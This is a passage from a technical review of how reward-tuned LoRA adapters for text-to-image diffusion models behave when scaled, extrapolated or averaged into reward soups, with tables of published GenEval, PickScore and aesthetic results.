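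An earlier method that restricted the noise itself still allowed reward hacking. When Zhai and colleagues used it with a reward for dark images, it produced almost completely black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt. Their own method, which penalizes an estimate of the KL divergence between images, kept more of what the prompt asked for. This result concerns noise, but limiting the weights poses a similar difficulty, because in both cases the engineer limits an input to the denoising process in the hope of limiting the output.

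### Linear mode connectivity

Research on linear mode connectivity studies how loss changes along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which interpolates between language models, defines a loss barrier of height ε as a point on the line where the loss exceeds the worse endpoint's by more than ε. Two models are linearly connected if the line has no significant barrier.

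Networks trained from separate random starts usually fail this test, partly because of the symmetries described above. Two such networks may learn similar features but store them in different neurons. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that connectivity often appears once researchers account for these symmetries, for example by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's.

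Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, trained a small diffusion model twice on photographs of flowers, from different random starts, and looked for a path of low loss between the two sets of weights. Moving all the layers together toward the other model failed. They found a curved path by moving a few layers at a time and retraining after every move. They also had to correct for the reduced variance caused by averaging independently trained weights. If two sets of weights are unrelated and have the same variance, their average has half that variance.

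These problems largely don't arise between a reward-tuned model and its base, because their neurons are already in matching positions and averaging two similar sets of weights hardly changes their variance. Yao and colleagues list shared early training as one of two conditions under which researchers commonly observe linear connectivity. For language models, *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports that interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned weights works surprisingly well.

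Shared training does not guarantee successful interpolation, though. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) examined straight lines between CLIP and several fine-tuned versions. Some of the lines contained models with much better accuracy, while others had barriers. These models were classifiers rather than diffusion models, but the comparison shows that the outcome can depend on the fine-tuning run.

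The best evidence for a reward-tuned generator comes from the penalized Flow-GRPO adapter, which Zhang and Liu tested at scales of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average success rate rose with each increase in scale for all six GenEval skills, so they found no barrier by that measure. However, this is a weak test. If the loss is the negative of the reward, the base model is the worse endpoint, so there is a barrier only if an intermediate model earns less reward than the base model. A path can easily pass this test while quality or variety changes unevenly along it.

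The response to scale can be much less regular when an adapter runs on a model it wasn't trained with. *DART* (2026) shows this for adapters reused on distilled video generators, which need only a few denoising steps. One of its experiments varies a single scale for the whole adapter and reports a retention score, which measures how much of the adapter's original function survives. The score is zero by definition without the adapter.

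| Adapter scale | Quality score | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.924 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.894 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.893 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.901 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.903 | −0.46 |

Retention rises, falls almost to zero, rises again and then collapses. Quality changes most in the first tenth of the range, where a proportional response would produce only a tenth of the total change. These adapters were not reward-tuned, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary scaling, but it suggests a risk in tuning an adapter on one model and then scaling it on a faster distilled version.

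### Measurements of weight distance and divergence

Weight distance can be a good guide to image distance when the models are otherwise similar. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, compared approximate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original. The average log weight error had a correlation of 0.88 with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look. The models were not reward-tuned, and a strong correlation across a wide range of errors doesn't show that halving the weight change has a predictable effect on the images.

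In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made the most detailed comparison of distance measures. They trained a small three-layer network to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions could solve the task perfectly. Across many runs, they tested how well each measure of change predicted the drop in accuracy. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains.

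| Measure of change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(starting model ‖ fine-tuned model) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned model ‖ starting model) | 0.93 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Activation change, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Some runs moved the weights a long way without forgetting, and others forgot despite small weight changes. The Fisher-weighted distance did poorly, although the λ² law implies that it closely approximates the KL divergence for small changes. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task and the divergence on the new one, which could explain the poor result. Their weight changes may also have been too large for the approximation to hold.

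The divergence in the top row runs in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. It averages over the starting model's outputs, so it rises more when fine-tuning makes some of them rare. When one of two equally common types of image falls to 1%, this divergence is 1.61 and the usual one is 0.64. It may therefore detect lost variety better, although the experiment measured forgotten skills, not variety.

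The evidence from language models is less clear. Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71 between KL divergence and forgetting in their models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets, and reports that a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. It estimated the divergence from 100 examples, which may have added noise. KL divergence probably predicts damage better than weight distance does, but imperfectly.

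Shenfeld and colleagues also found that numerical precision can distort measurements of weight change. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format, reinforcement learning seemed to leave most weights untouched because the format could not store small updates. The same training in a more precise format changed the weights throughout and gave identical performance.

Rounding can also interfere with adapter scaling. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Merging a learned change of 0.006 into a weight of 1 rounds the result up to 1.0078, but merging half the change rounds it back to 1. Merging a scaled adapter in bfloat16 may therefore remove more of the change than λ indicates. Keeping the adapter separate or storing the merged weights in a more precise format avoids this.

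Other studies of image and video generators have measured the effects of adapters layer by layer:

- *Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs* (2026) argues that the size of a weight update is a poor measure of its importance. For each prompt, it computes the KL divergence between a layer's features with and without the adapter. The same adapter can matter a great deal in a layer for one prompt and much less for another.
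- *LiON-LoRA* (2025) studied adapters that control camera movement in video. The size of their outputs varied widely between samples and between layers, which made it hard to choose one scale in advance. *LiON-LoRA* therefore normalizes the output of each adapter in each layer before combining them.

Both studies combined adapters trained for different purposes, and neither used reward tuning. They support the point that the same value of λ can correspond to different amounts of change across layers and prompts.

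No one appears to have published the KL divergence along the scaling path of a reward-tuned image model. Jena and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence, but only for models trained with different KL coefficients. For scaled adapters, they measured FID, recall and spectral distance. Zhang and Liu measured success rates along the path but measured variety only at its two ends. *FouRA* (2024) measured LPIPS distances between images from style adapters, which were not trained on a reward, and found that ordinary LoRA often produced nearly identical images at high strength. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compares weight changes with KL divergence in language models, across training checkpoints and layers.

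The missing measurement would take little compute. For each scale λ, a researcher would generate images with a sampler that adds noise, run the base model on the same noisy images, and sum the squared differences between the two models' predictions, weighted by c_t. This sum would be only an upper bound on the divergence between finished images. If the λ² law held up to the tuned model, the sum at λ = 0.5 would be a quarter of the sum at λ = 1. Repeating the comparison on one fixed set of noisy images would show how much of any departure from that ratio comes from the network's nonlinear response and how much comes from the scaled models producing different noisy images during sampling.

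## How reward, quality and diversity change as the adapter scale rises

Clark and colleagues describe the path from the base model to the tuned model as smooth, which could mean any of three things:

- **Gradual pictures:** for a fixed prompt and seed, the image changes little by little as λ rises.
- **Steady averages:** average scores over many prompts and seeds change without jumps.
- **An efficient trade-off:** there is no wasted stretch, meaning a range of λ where the user gives up reward and gets no quality or variety in return.

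None of these guarantees the others. If each of 100 prompts switches abruptly from failure to success at a different value of λ, the average success rate can still rise steadily. If lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 changes the images gradually and reduces reward but doesn't make them more varied, that range is useless to someone who wants variety.

Judged by eye, the galleries in DRaFT and *ShortFT* suggest that images change gradually as the adapter scale rises. Jena and colleagues plotted the trade-off as frontiers. Zhang and Liu provide the most detailed measurements of averages.

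### Success rates at five adapter scales

Zhang and Liu tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the Flow-GRPO adapter trained on GenEval with a KL penalty, setting the adapter scale λ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At each scale, they generated 16 images for each of their 553 test prompts. They used the same seeds at every scale and a deterministic sampler, so any difference between scales comes from the adapter. As in their other tests, an image counted as correct only if it had exactly the requested objects, colours and positions.

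They report two success rates. Pass@1 is the chance that a single image is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k images is correct. If m of a prompt's n images are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−m, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct image. With 2 correct images out of 16, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. With only 16 images per prompt, pass@16 is simply the share of prompts that the model got right at least once.

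Pass@1 rose with every increase in scale:

| λ | Single object | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Two coloured objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
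| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The averages change smoothly at this spacing, although there could be a jump between two of the five scales tested. The gains are uneven. Over all prompts, the four quarter steps add 0.14, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05. For position prompts, such as "a dog right of a tie", they add 0.17, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.08, so the middle two steps account for 68% of the improvement.

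Stepping back from λ = 1 to 0.75 loses 12% of the overall gain, and stepping back to 0.5 loses 37%. A proportional response would lose 25% and 50%. The bowl approximation behind the penalty lemma predicts losses of 6% and 25%, so it is too optimistic for this adapter, but it is right that the first part of the way back is cheap. (The approximation concerns average reward, which gives partial credit, so strict success is only a rough test of it.)

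Position improves more slowly at first than most skills, partly because the model must both draw two objects and arrange them correctly. The base model draws both objects in 40% of its images and arranges them correctly in 39% of those. The tuned model's rates are 96% and 98%. The success rate is the product of these two rates, so if both rose linearly with λ, it would gain 0.13 in the first quarter of the range and 0.26 in the last. The measured curve also starts slowly, but it flattens at the end because both rates are already close to their maximum. The success rate is 0.86 at λ = 0.75, so each of the two rates must be at least 0.86 there.

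This also affects a stricter test of connectivity than the absence of a barrier. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which studies models tuned on different rewards, requires every interpolated model's reward to exceed the straight line between the endpoints' rewards. If we apply this test to pass@1 here, five of the six skills meet it at all three intermediate scales. Position falls short at λ = 0.25, scoring 0.33 against about 0.36 on the line, but a gap that small could be chance.

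### What 16 attempts add

Pass@16 changes much less for most skills:

| λ | Single object | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Two coloured objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
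| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

For the first four skills, it changes by at most 0.05. The base model already solves nearly all of those prompts occasionally, and the adapter makes it solve them regularly. The small declines near λ = 1 for the two-object and colour skills are about one prompt each.

For position, the number of prompts with no correct image falls from 40 out of 100 to 18, then 4, then 0. Drawing more images from the base model works less well than tuning it. When Zhang and Liu drew 128 images per position prompt from the base model, at least one was correct for 89% of the prompts, whereas a single image from the tuned model is correct 94% of the time.

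Pass@16 reaches its maximum before pass@1 does, but Zhang and Liu point out that any rising success rate has this effect, so it doesn't mean that the adapter acts in two stages. For example, if a prompt's success rate rises from 5% to 20%, pass@1 gains only 15 percentage points, while pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, rises from 56% to 97%.

A user who generates 16 images and keeps the best might therefore prefer half scale. Over all prompts, pass@16 is 0.97 at half scale and 0.99 at full scale. But pass@16 assumes that the user, or a program, always finds the correct image when there is one. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the base model with the same tuned model on 398 new prompts. With a perfect picker, the best of about 8 base images matched one tuned image. When a vision-language model picked the image, even 32 base images weren't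 enough to match it.

### Human labels at the two ends

Zhang and Liu scored every image with the object detector that had supplied the training reward, so their curves could partly reflect the detector's errors. Bhatnagar provides a check at λ = 0 and λ = 1, with 6,371 labels from three people who didn't know which model had produced each image.

Prompts that specify a position also differ from the others when people label the images. On position prompts, people found a correct image among 8 base images only 52% of the time, while 92% of single tuned images were correct. On the other prompts, at least one of the first 3 base images was correct about as often as a single tuned image.

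But the human labels also suggest that a detector exaggerates the gain. In one comparison, the vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the base model, and people judged its picks correct 5.5 percentage points less often than single images from the tuned model. A detector-based judge similar to the GenEval reward measured a gap almost twice as large, because it missed more of the base model's correct images than of the tuned model's. If the reward's own detector makes the same mistake, the curves above start too low and rise too steeply. No one seems to have collected human ratings at the intermediate scales, for this adapter or for any other reward-tuned image model.

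### The missing diversity curve

Zhang and Liu measured diversity only at the endpoints of the adapter scale, not at λ = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The average distance between images generated from the same prompt fell from 0.36 with no adapter to 0.24 at full scale. In their appendix, which splits the results by skill, the drop was largest for position, from 0.39 to 0.22, and smallest for single objects, from 0.30 to 0.23.

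The success rates can't substitute for a measure of diversity, because a model that draws the same correct picture for every seed has a pass@k of 1 for every k.

Whether scaling back is worthwhile for this adapter depends on the shape of the missing curve:

- If variety falls in proportion to λ, the distance is 0.27 at λ = 0.75. The user recovers a quarter of the lost variety for 12% of the success gain.
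- If variety falls along the same curve as success rises, that step recovers only 12% of the loss, and scaling back gives no special advantage.
- If most of the loss happens below λ = 0.25, going from 1 to 0.75 costs success and recovers almost nothing. This would be a wasted stretch.

The sweep already produced 16 images per prompt at every scale, so filling in the curve would require only computing the distances between them.

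### When an intermediate scale is best

Success is highest at λ = 1 for all six skills, so the trained reward alone gives no reason to scale this adapter down. An intermediate scale is best only if something else the user cares about gets worse as λ rises.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which training maximizes, from the true objective. Let q(λ) be the true objective, here called quality, at adapter scale λ, and suppose that it changes smoothly. If q is rising at λ = 0 and falling at λ = 1, it is highest somewhere between them. The proxy reward can keep rising over the whole range, so the user can't use it to tell where quality starts to fall.

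A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose the benefit of tuning follows the bowl approximation, G·(1 − (1−λ)²), and the harm follows the square law for small changes, H·λ². Quality is the benefit minus the harm. Setting its slope to zero gives

2G(1−λ) − 2Hλ = 0, so λ = G/(G + H)

With G = 12 and H = 4, the best scale is 0.75. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| λ | Benefit, which the reward measures | Harm, which it misses | Quality |
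|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 11.25 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Scaling back works here because the harm fades faster than the benefit as λ falls. If the harm were always a third of the benefit, quality would be two thirds of the benefit at every scale, and λ = 1 would be best even though tuning did some harm. If the harm always exceeded the benefit, the base model would be best.

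*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward often keeps rising late in training while artefacts appear, colours become oversaturated and the style turns monotonous. Scaling down the adapter may not retrace these changes, because it moves the weights along a straight line towards the base model, and late training may have moved them in a different direction. An overtrained adapter is a good candidate for scaling back, but its best scale still has to be measured.

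An intermediate scale can also be best because one endpoint is unusable. *DreamPainter* (2025) tested an adapter that lets an image-editing model work from a reference picture. Visual inspection showed that images became more varied as the scale was lowered to 0.4, and that quality collapsed below that. At λ = 0, the model can't use the reference picture at all. Reward-tuned adapters mostly avoid this problem because their base models can already do the task.

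### One scale for many prompts

The best scale depends on the ratio of benefit to harm, which can vary from prompt to prompt. In the invented example, a second prompt with the same benefit but three times the harm (H = 12) has a best scale of 0.5, where its quality is 6. Its quality falls to 4.5 at λ = 0.75 and to zero at λ = 1.

A shared scale of 0.6 gives the two prompts scores of 8.64 and 5.76, compared with 9 and 6 at their own best scales. No single scale is best for both, but the shared scale loses little quality because both curves are nearly flat around their peaks. The loss would be much larger if quality dropped sharply on either side of the best scale, or if one prompt did best with the base model and the other with the full adapter.

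In the Flow-GRPO sweep, how much of the gain is lost at a reduced scale varies by skill. At λ = 0.5, position keeps 55% of its gain, while each of the other skills keeps about 70%. At λ = 0.75 the difference disappears, and position keeps 90%. A scale of 0.5 is therefore less suitable for a user who wants objects in particular places than for one who only wants the right colours.

The best scale varies more among adapters with other purposes. *SACE* (2026) tested adapters that remove a concept from an image generator, looking for the scale at which each one removed the most without ruining the image. For one method, the best scale was 4 for nudity but 1 for Van Gogh's style and for churches. Across all methods and concepts, the best scales ranged from 1 to 5.

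An engineer can choose a separate scale for each adapter. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) did this for 24 language model checkpoints, using the same five scales as Zhang and Liu. Its rule uses a separate calibration set to estimate an upper limit on the regression rate at each scale. It then picks the largest scale at which that limit is no more than 10%, provided the same is true at every smaller nonzero scale. The rule chose λ = 1 for 17 checkpoints, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one.

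On average, the chosen scales improved on the original models by 8 percentage points. Using 0.75 for every checkpoint did almost as well, with a difference of 0.38 points and a confidence interval that included zero. This gives some support to 0.75 as a default, but only for tasks where success is easy to score, and the rule didn't consider diversity.

### Scales above 1

The scaling formula also accepts values above 1, which exaggerate the learned change. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) proposed this for language models. It assumes that the tuned model lies partway between the base model and a better model further along the same line. The new weights are

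θ_tuned + α·(θ_tuned − θ_base)

which is an adapter scale of 1 + α.

The bowl approximation predicts that extrapolating past λ = 1 will fail once training is complete. If the tuned model is at the bottom of the bowl, λ = 1.5 loses as much reward as λ = 0.5. If extrapolation does raise reward, that suggests that training stopped early or that the approximation is wrong. In the Flow-GRPO sweep, raising λ from 0.75 to 1 still added 0.05 to overall success, so a scale slightly above 1 might well have added a little more.

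Most tests of weight extrapolation use language models. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extended the line through two checkpoints of the same reinforcement-learning run. As the step grew longer, accuracy on AIME24 rose and then fell. According to the paper, two checkpoints give only an estimate of the direction of training, and a longer step magnifies the error.

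*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) interpolated between code-writing models that prioritized correct and efficient programs to different degrees. Extrapolating past the endpoints continued the same trade-off up to a point, after which the models degraded. The usable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a 32-billion-parameter one.

The choice of line matters too. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) used two versions of a model that generates motion scenarios, one tuned for realism and the other for adversarial behaviour. Extending the line between them quickly produced unstable models. Adding multiples of a learned preference change was much steadier. If both versions started from the same model, the reason may be that going past the adversarial version also subtracts some of the realism training:

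θ_base + λ·Δ_adversarial − (λ − 1)·Δ_realism

Scaling a single adapter above 1 is closer to the steadier method, because it subtracts no other training.

For reward-tuned image models, the published tests above λ = 1 seem to extrapolate predictions rather than weights, so they are an unreliable guide to adapter scaling. To second order, the gap between extrapolated predictions and those of a model with scaled weights is proportional to λ(1−λ), which makes it eight times as large at λ = 2 as at λ = 0.5.

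When the scale is applied to predictions, the effect often grows steadily up to a point and then levels off. Jin and colleagues used a model rewarded for producing images that compress well, and its image files were 45% of the size of the base model's. Extrapolating to λ = 1.6 reduced them to 18%, but raising λ to 2.2 only reduced them to 17%. For a model tuned to fill in missing parts of pictures, the preference reward rose from 0.358 at λ = 1 to 0.368 at λ = 1.4, then slipped to 0.366 at λ = 1.6.

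They also tested whether different GenEval skills peak at different values of λ. Counting was best at λ = 1.4, while position was still improving at 1.6. But GenEval uses four images per prompt, so the changes between those two settings are only three images for counting and two for position, too few to show that the peaks differ. *STEP-OPD* (2026) provides clearer evidence. It trained a model to imitate extrapolated predictions and found that the best extrapolation strength differed between GenEval, text rendering and aesthetics, with results generally declining beyond it.

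The adapter scale that gives the highest reward may be higher than the one that gives the best-looking images. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) varied the strength of a similar guidance method. Rewards generally improved up to a weight of about 6 and then dropped, but the images looked less natural as the weight increased.

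## Averaging adapters trained on different rewards

Adapter scaling averages a tuned model with its base model. The same arithmetic can average several tuned models, each trained on a different reward, into one model called a reward soup. Users disagree about how to balance rewards, and training a separate model for every balance takes a lot of compute. A soup needs only one training run per reward, and the user can choose the balance afterward.

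### The base model as an ingredient

Let Δ₁ to Δ_N be the weight changes from N training runs that all started from the same base model. With mixing weights w₁ to w_N, the soup is

θ_soup = θ_base + w₁·Δ₁ + … + w_N·Δ_N

Adding a weighted sum of adapters to the base model is equivalent to averaging the tuned models' full weights, with the base model getting the remaining share, 1 − (w₁ + … + w_N). That share is zero when the mixing weights sum to one. If two adapters get 0.4 each, the base model's share is 0.2, and the result is the equal soup at an adapter scale of 0.8. The mixing weights therefore set both the balance between rewards and the distance from the base model.

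Averaging scales down every adapter, even when the mixing weights sum to one. With four adapters weighted equally, each is applied at a quarter of its strength. Changes that all four share keep their full strength, while a change found in only one shrinks to a quarter. This could weaken reward hacking if each reward has different flaws. It might also restore some variety to the outputs, but no one appears to have published a measurement of variety for a reward soup.

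The mixing weights don't have to sum to one. Suppose one adapter changes weights that affect only the first reward, and another changes weights that affect only the second. Adding both at full strength would keep both gains, while the equal soup would lose a quarter of each under the bowl approximation. *Rewarded soups* proves that soups come close to the best available trade-offs when the rewards are bowl-shaped and their curvatures share the same main directions. Soups match those trade-offs exactly if each direction also matters equally to every reward, which is not the case in the two-adapter example.

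### Averaging the products or the factors

A LoRA adapter stores its weight change as two matrices, B and A, so there are two ways to average a pair of adapters. The exact way averages the products:

w·B₁A₁ + (1−w)·B₂A₂

The other way averages the B matrices, averages the A matrices, and then multiplies. This gives

w²·B₁A₁ + (1−w)²·B₂A₂ + w(1−w)·(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last part consists of cross terms, which multiply one matrix from one adapter by one matrix from the other. Neither training run tested these combinations. Each adapter's own contribution is also smaller, because it is scaled by w² instead of w.

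For example, suppose one adapter adds 1 to the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 matrix and the other adds 1 to the bottom-right entry. In the first adapter, both factors are (1, 0), and in the second, both are (0, 1).

| Equal average of the two adapters | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Factor by factor | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

A more extreme case is an adapter and a copy of it with every sign in B and A flipped. Both have the same product BA, so they produce identical images, but averaging their factors gives zero, which leaves the base model unchanged.

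Averaging the factors A and B separately differs from averaging the products BA by w(1−w)·(B₁−B₂)(A₁−A₂), so it is accurate when the adapters have similar factors. This is usually true of nearby checkpoints from one run. Factor-wise averaging might also be accurate for separate runs if they started with the same random A and barely changed it.

An engineer can store the exact average of two adapters as a single adapter by joining their factors. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, stacked the two A matrices vertically and placed ½B₁ and ½B₂ side by side. Multiplying the joined matrices gives ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂. This doubled the rank r from 64 to 128, so they also doubled the LoRA constant α from 128 to 256 to keep the scaling factor α/r the same.

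### Early soups for image generators

The first soup experiment on an image generator, in *Rewarded soups*, used a 2.2-billion-parameter diffusion model and two aesthetic rewards, one from a set of rated photographs and the other from a mix of real-life and manga images. The base model generated 10,000 images. For each reward, the researchers discarded the lower-scoring half and trained about 10% of the model's weights on the rest, giving higher-reward images more influence.

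Every soup between the two tuned models scored above the straight line connecting them. The soups also beat models trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards. Soups with a 10% or 20% share of the manga-influenced model even beat the photograph-tuned model on the photograph reward. The tuned models were trained in a single offline round, never on their own images, so they probably moved less from the base model than they would have with reinforcement learning. A model that perfectly imitated the better half of the base model's images would have a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.7, or somewhat more with the extra weight given to high-reward images.

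Clark and colleagues mixed DRaFT adapters trained on different rewards and published images that blend the adapters' styles, but they gave no scores. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reported scores in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. Their method, AlignProp, resembles DRaFT but sends the reward gradient back through a random number of denoising steps. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for the LAION aesthetic score and for compressibility, which favours plain images that make small files, and averaged the two adapters equally.

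| Model | Aesthetic score | Compressibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for aesthetics | 7.13 | 5.57 |
| Tuned for compressibility | 5.32 | 8.32 |
| Midpoint of the two models' scores | 6.23 | 6.95 |
| Soup | 6.61 | 7.92 |

The soup beat the midpoint on both scores, although the two rewards conflict. Prabhudesai and colleagues define the average over the LoRA weights themselves, which suggests that they averaged the factors.

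### Merging once or many times

In *MapReduce LoRA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested soups on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used Flow-GRPO to train one adapter each for GenEval, PickScore and the accuracy of text in images. They then compared a soup of the three adapters with joint training on all three rewards and with their own method, which merges adapters repeatedly.

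| Model | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 |
| Tuned on GenEval | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.65 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.72 |
| Tuned on text accuracy | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.93 |
| Average of the three tuned models' scores | 0.79 | 22.34 | 0.77 |
| Soup | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.81 |
| Joint training | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.94 |
| Four rounds of merging | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.92 |

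The equal-weight soup scored about the same as the average of its ingredients. It improved on the base model on every metric but fell well short of each specialist on that specialist's own metric. Results on another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, followed the same pattern. Joint training did much better on GenEval and text but gained little on PickScore. A second version of joint training, which mixed the rewards as well as the prompts, barely improved on base Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but on FLUX.1-dev it did about as well as the first version.

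MapReduce LoRA trains each adapter briefly on its own reward, merges the average of the adapters into the base weights, and restarts all the adapters from the merged model. When the rounds are short, this resembles joint training. With one plain gradient step per round, averaging the updates is the same as taking a step on the average reward. Longer rounds let each adapter specialize before averaging can correct it.

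Chen and colleagues varied the number of merges while keeping the total number of training steps fixed. Compared with one merge, ten merges raised the GenEval score by about 12%, the text score by about 11%, and PickScore by 1.6%. Most of the improvement came from the first four merges.

They also prove that repeated merging converges to a point where no small weight change improves the average reward. But the proof assumes that merging settles at the same point as joint training would, which is exactly true only for very short rounds. For example, suppose a model has a single weight and is trained on two rewards. The first reward has curvature 10 and peaks at 1, while the second has curvature 1 and peaks at 0. The average reward peaks at about 0.91, but with the longest rounds the proof allows, repeated merging settles at about 0.85. If every adapter trained to its own optimum in each round,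 merging would give 0.5 every time.

Repeated merging also removes the main convenience of a soup, which is being able to choose the mixing weights after training. The engineer has to choose them before the next round begins, so a user who wants a very different balance may need a new series of training runs.

### The FLUX.2 soups

Ban and colleagues made their soups with a much larger generator, FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion parameters. They trained it with a preference reward plus automatic checks on whether each image followed its prompt. The preference reward was PickScore in one version and, in the other, a model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which generators made them.

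For each preference reward, they trained two adapters. The second run added a veto that withheld any positive preference reward from images with garbled text or an unwanted photographic style. They then averaged the best checkpoints from the two runs. As a control, they averaged two checkpoints from the run with the veto. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as the judge, preferred each model's images to the base model's on 1,000 prompts.

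| Model | Arena reward (%) | PickScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the veto | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| Trained with the veto | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Soup of two checkpoints from one run | 64.4 | 56.1 |
| Soup of both runs | 66.0 | 62.6 |

The soup of both runs beat the better single checkpoint by 1.8 percentage points with the Arena reward and by 4.5 with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gains were only 0.5 and 1.2 points. The 95% confidence intervals for the soup and the better checkpoint overlap heavily in the Arena case and slightly in the PickScore case, and each recipe had only one random seed. On 791 prompts from a separate benchmark, the soup won 60.1% of comparisons with the base model, while each single checkpoint won 56.3%.

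Results from human votes on Arena were similar. The soup scored 1,202, the single checkpoint trained without the veto scored 1,190, and the base model scored 1,133. The soup's 12-point lead over the single checkpoint corresponds to winning about 52% of direct comparisons and is within the soup's 13-point margin of error. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore came from training, and averaging added a little.

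The control suggests that combining different runs matters more than averaging itself. The PickScore comparison is cleaner because both soups averaged the factors. With the Arena reward, the soup of both runs was exact while the control was factor-wise, so the two differ in averaging method as well as in whether they combine different runs.

Neither control tests whether the gain comes partly from shrinking the weight change. Averaging two runs halves any change that only one of them learned, which might help even if combining the runs adds nothing else useful. A single adapter at a scale of 0.75, for example, would be a useful comparison. The two runs also shared all their rewards apart from the veto, so the experiment is closer to averaging two versions of one model than to balancing competing goals.

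### Diffusion Blend's contrary result

Cheng and colleagues found that soups did badly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used DPOK with a KL penalty to train one model on ImageReward and another on VILA, an aesthetic scoring model whose output they rescaled to run from −2 to 2. They then combined the two trained models with equal weights and tested the results on 1,000 prompts about coloured objects.

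| Model | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Tuned on ImageReward | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Tuned on aesthetics | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Soup | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Retrained on the average of the two rewards | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Prediction mixing | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| One adapter per step | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The averaged adapter kept only about 16% of each specialist's gain. It scored far below the average of the two specialists' scores, which was 0.11 for ImageReward and 0.15 for aesthetics. Prediction mixing, which averages the two tuned models' outputs at each denoising step, scored 0.24, the same as retraining on the average of the two rewards.

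The soup fell further short when Cheng and colleagues added compressibility as a third reward and PickScore as a fourth. The table shows the average improvement over the base model, with equal weights throughout.

| Number of rewards | Soup | Prediction mixing | One adapter per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

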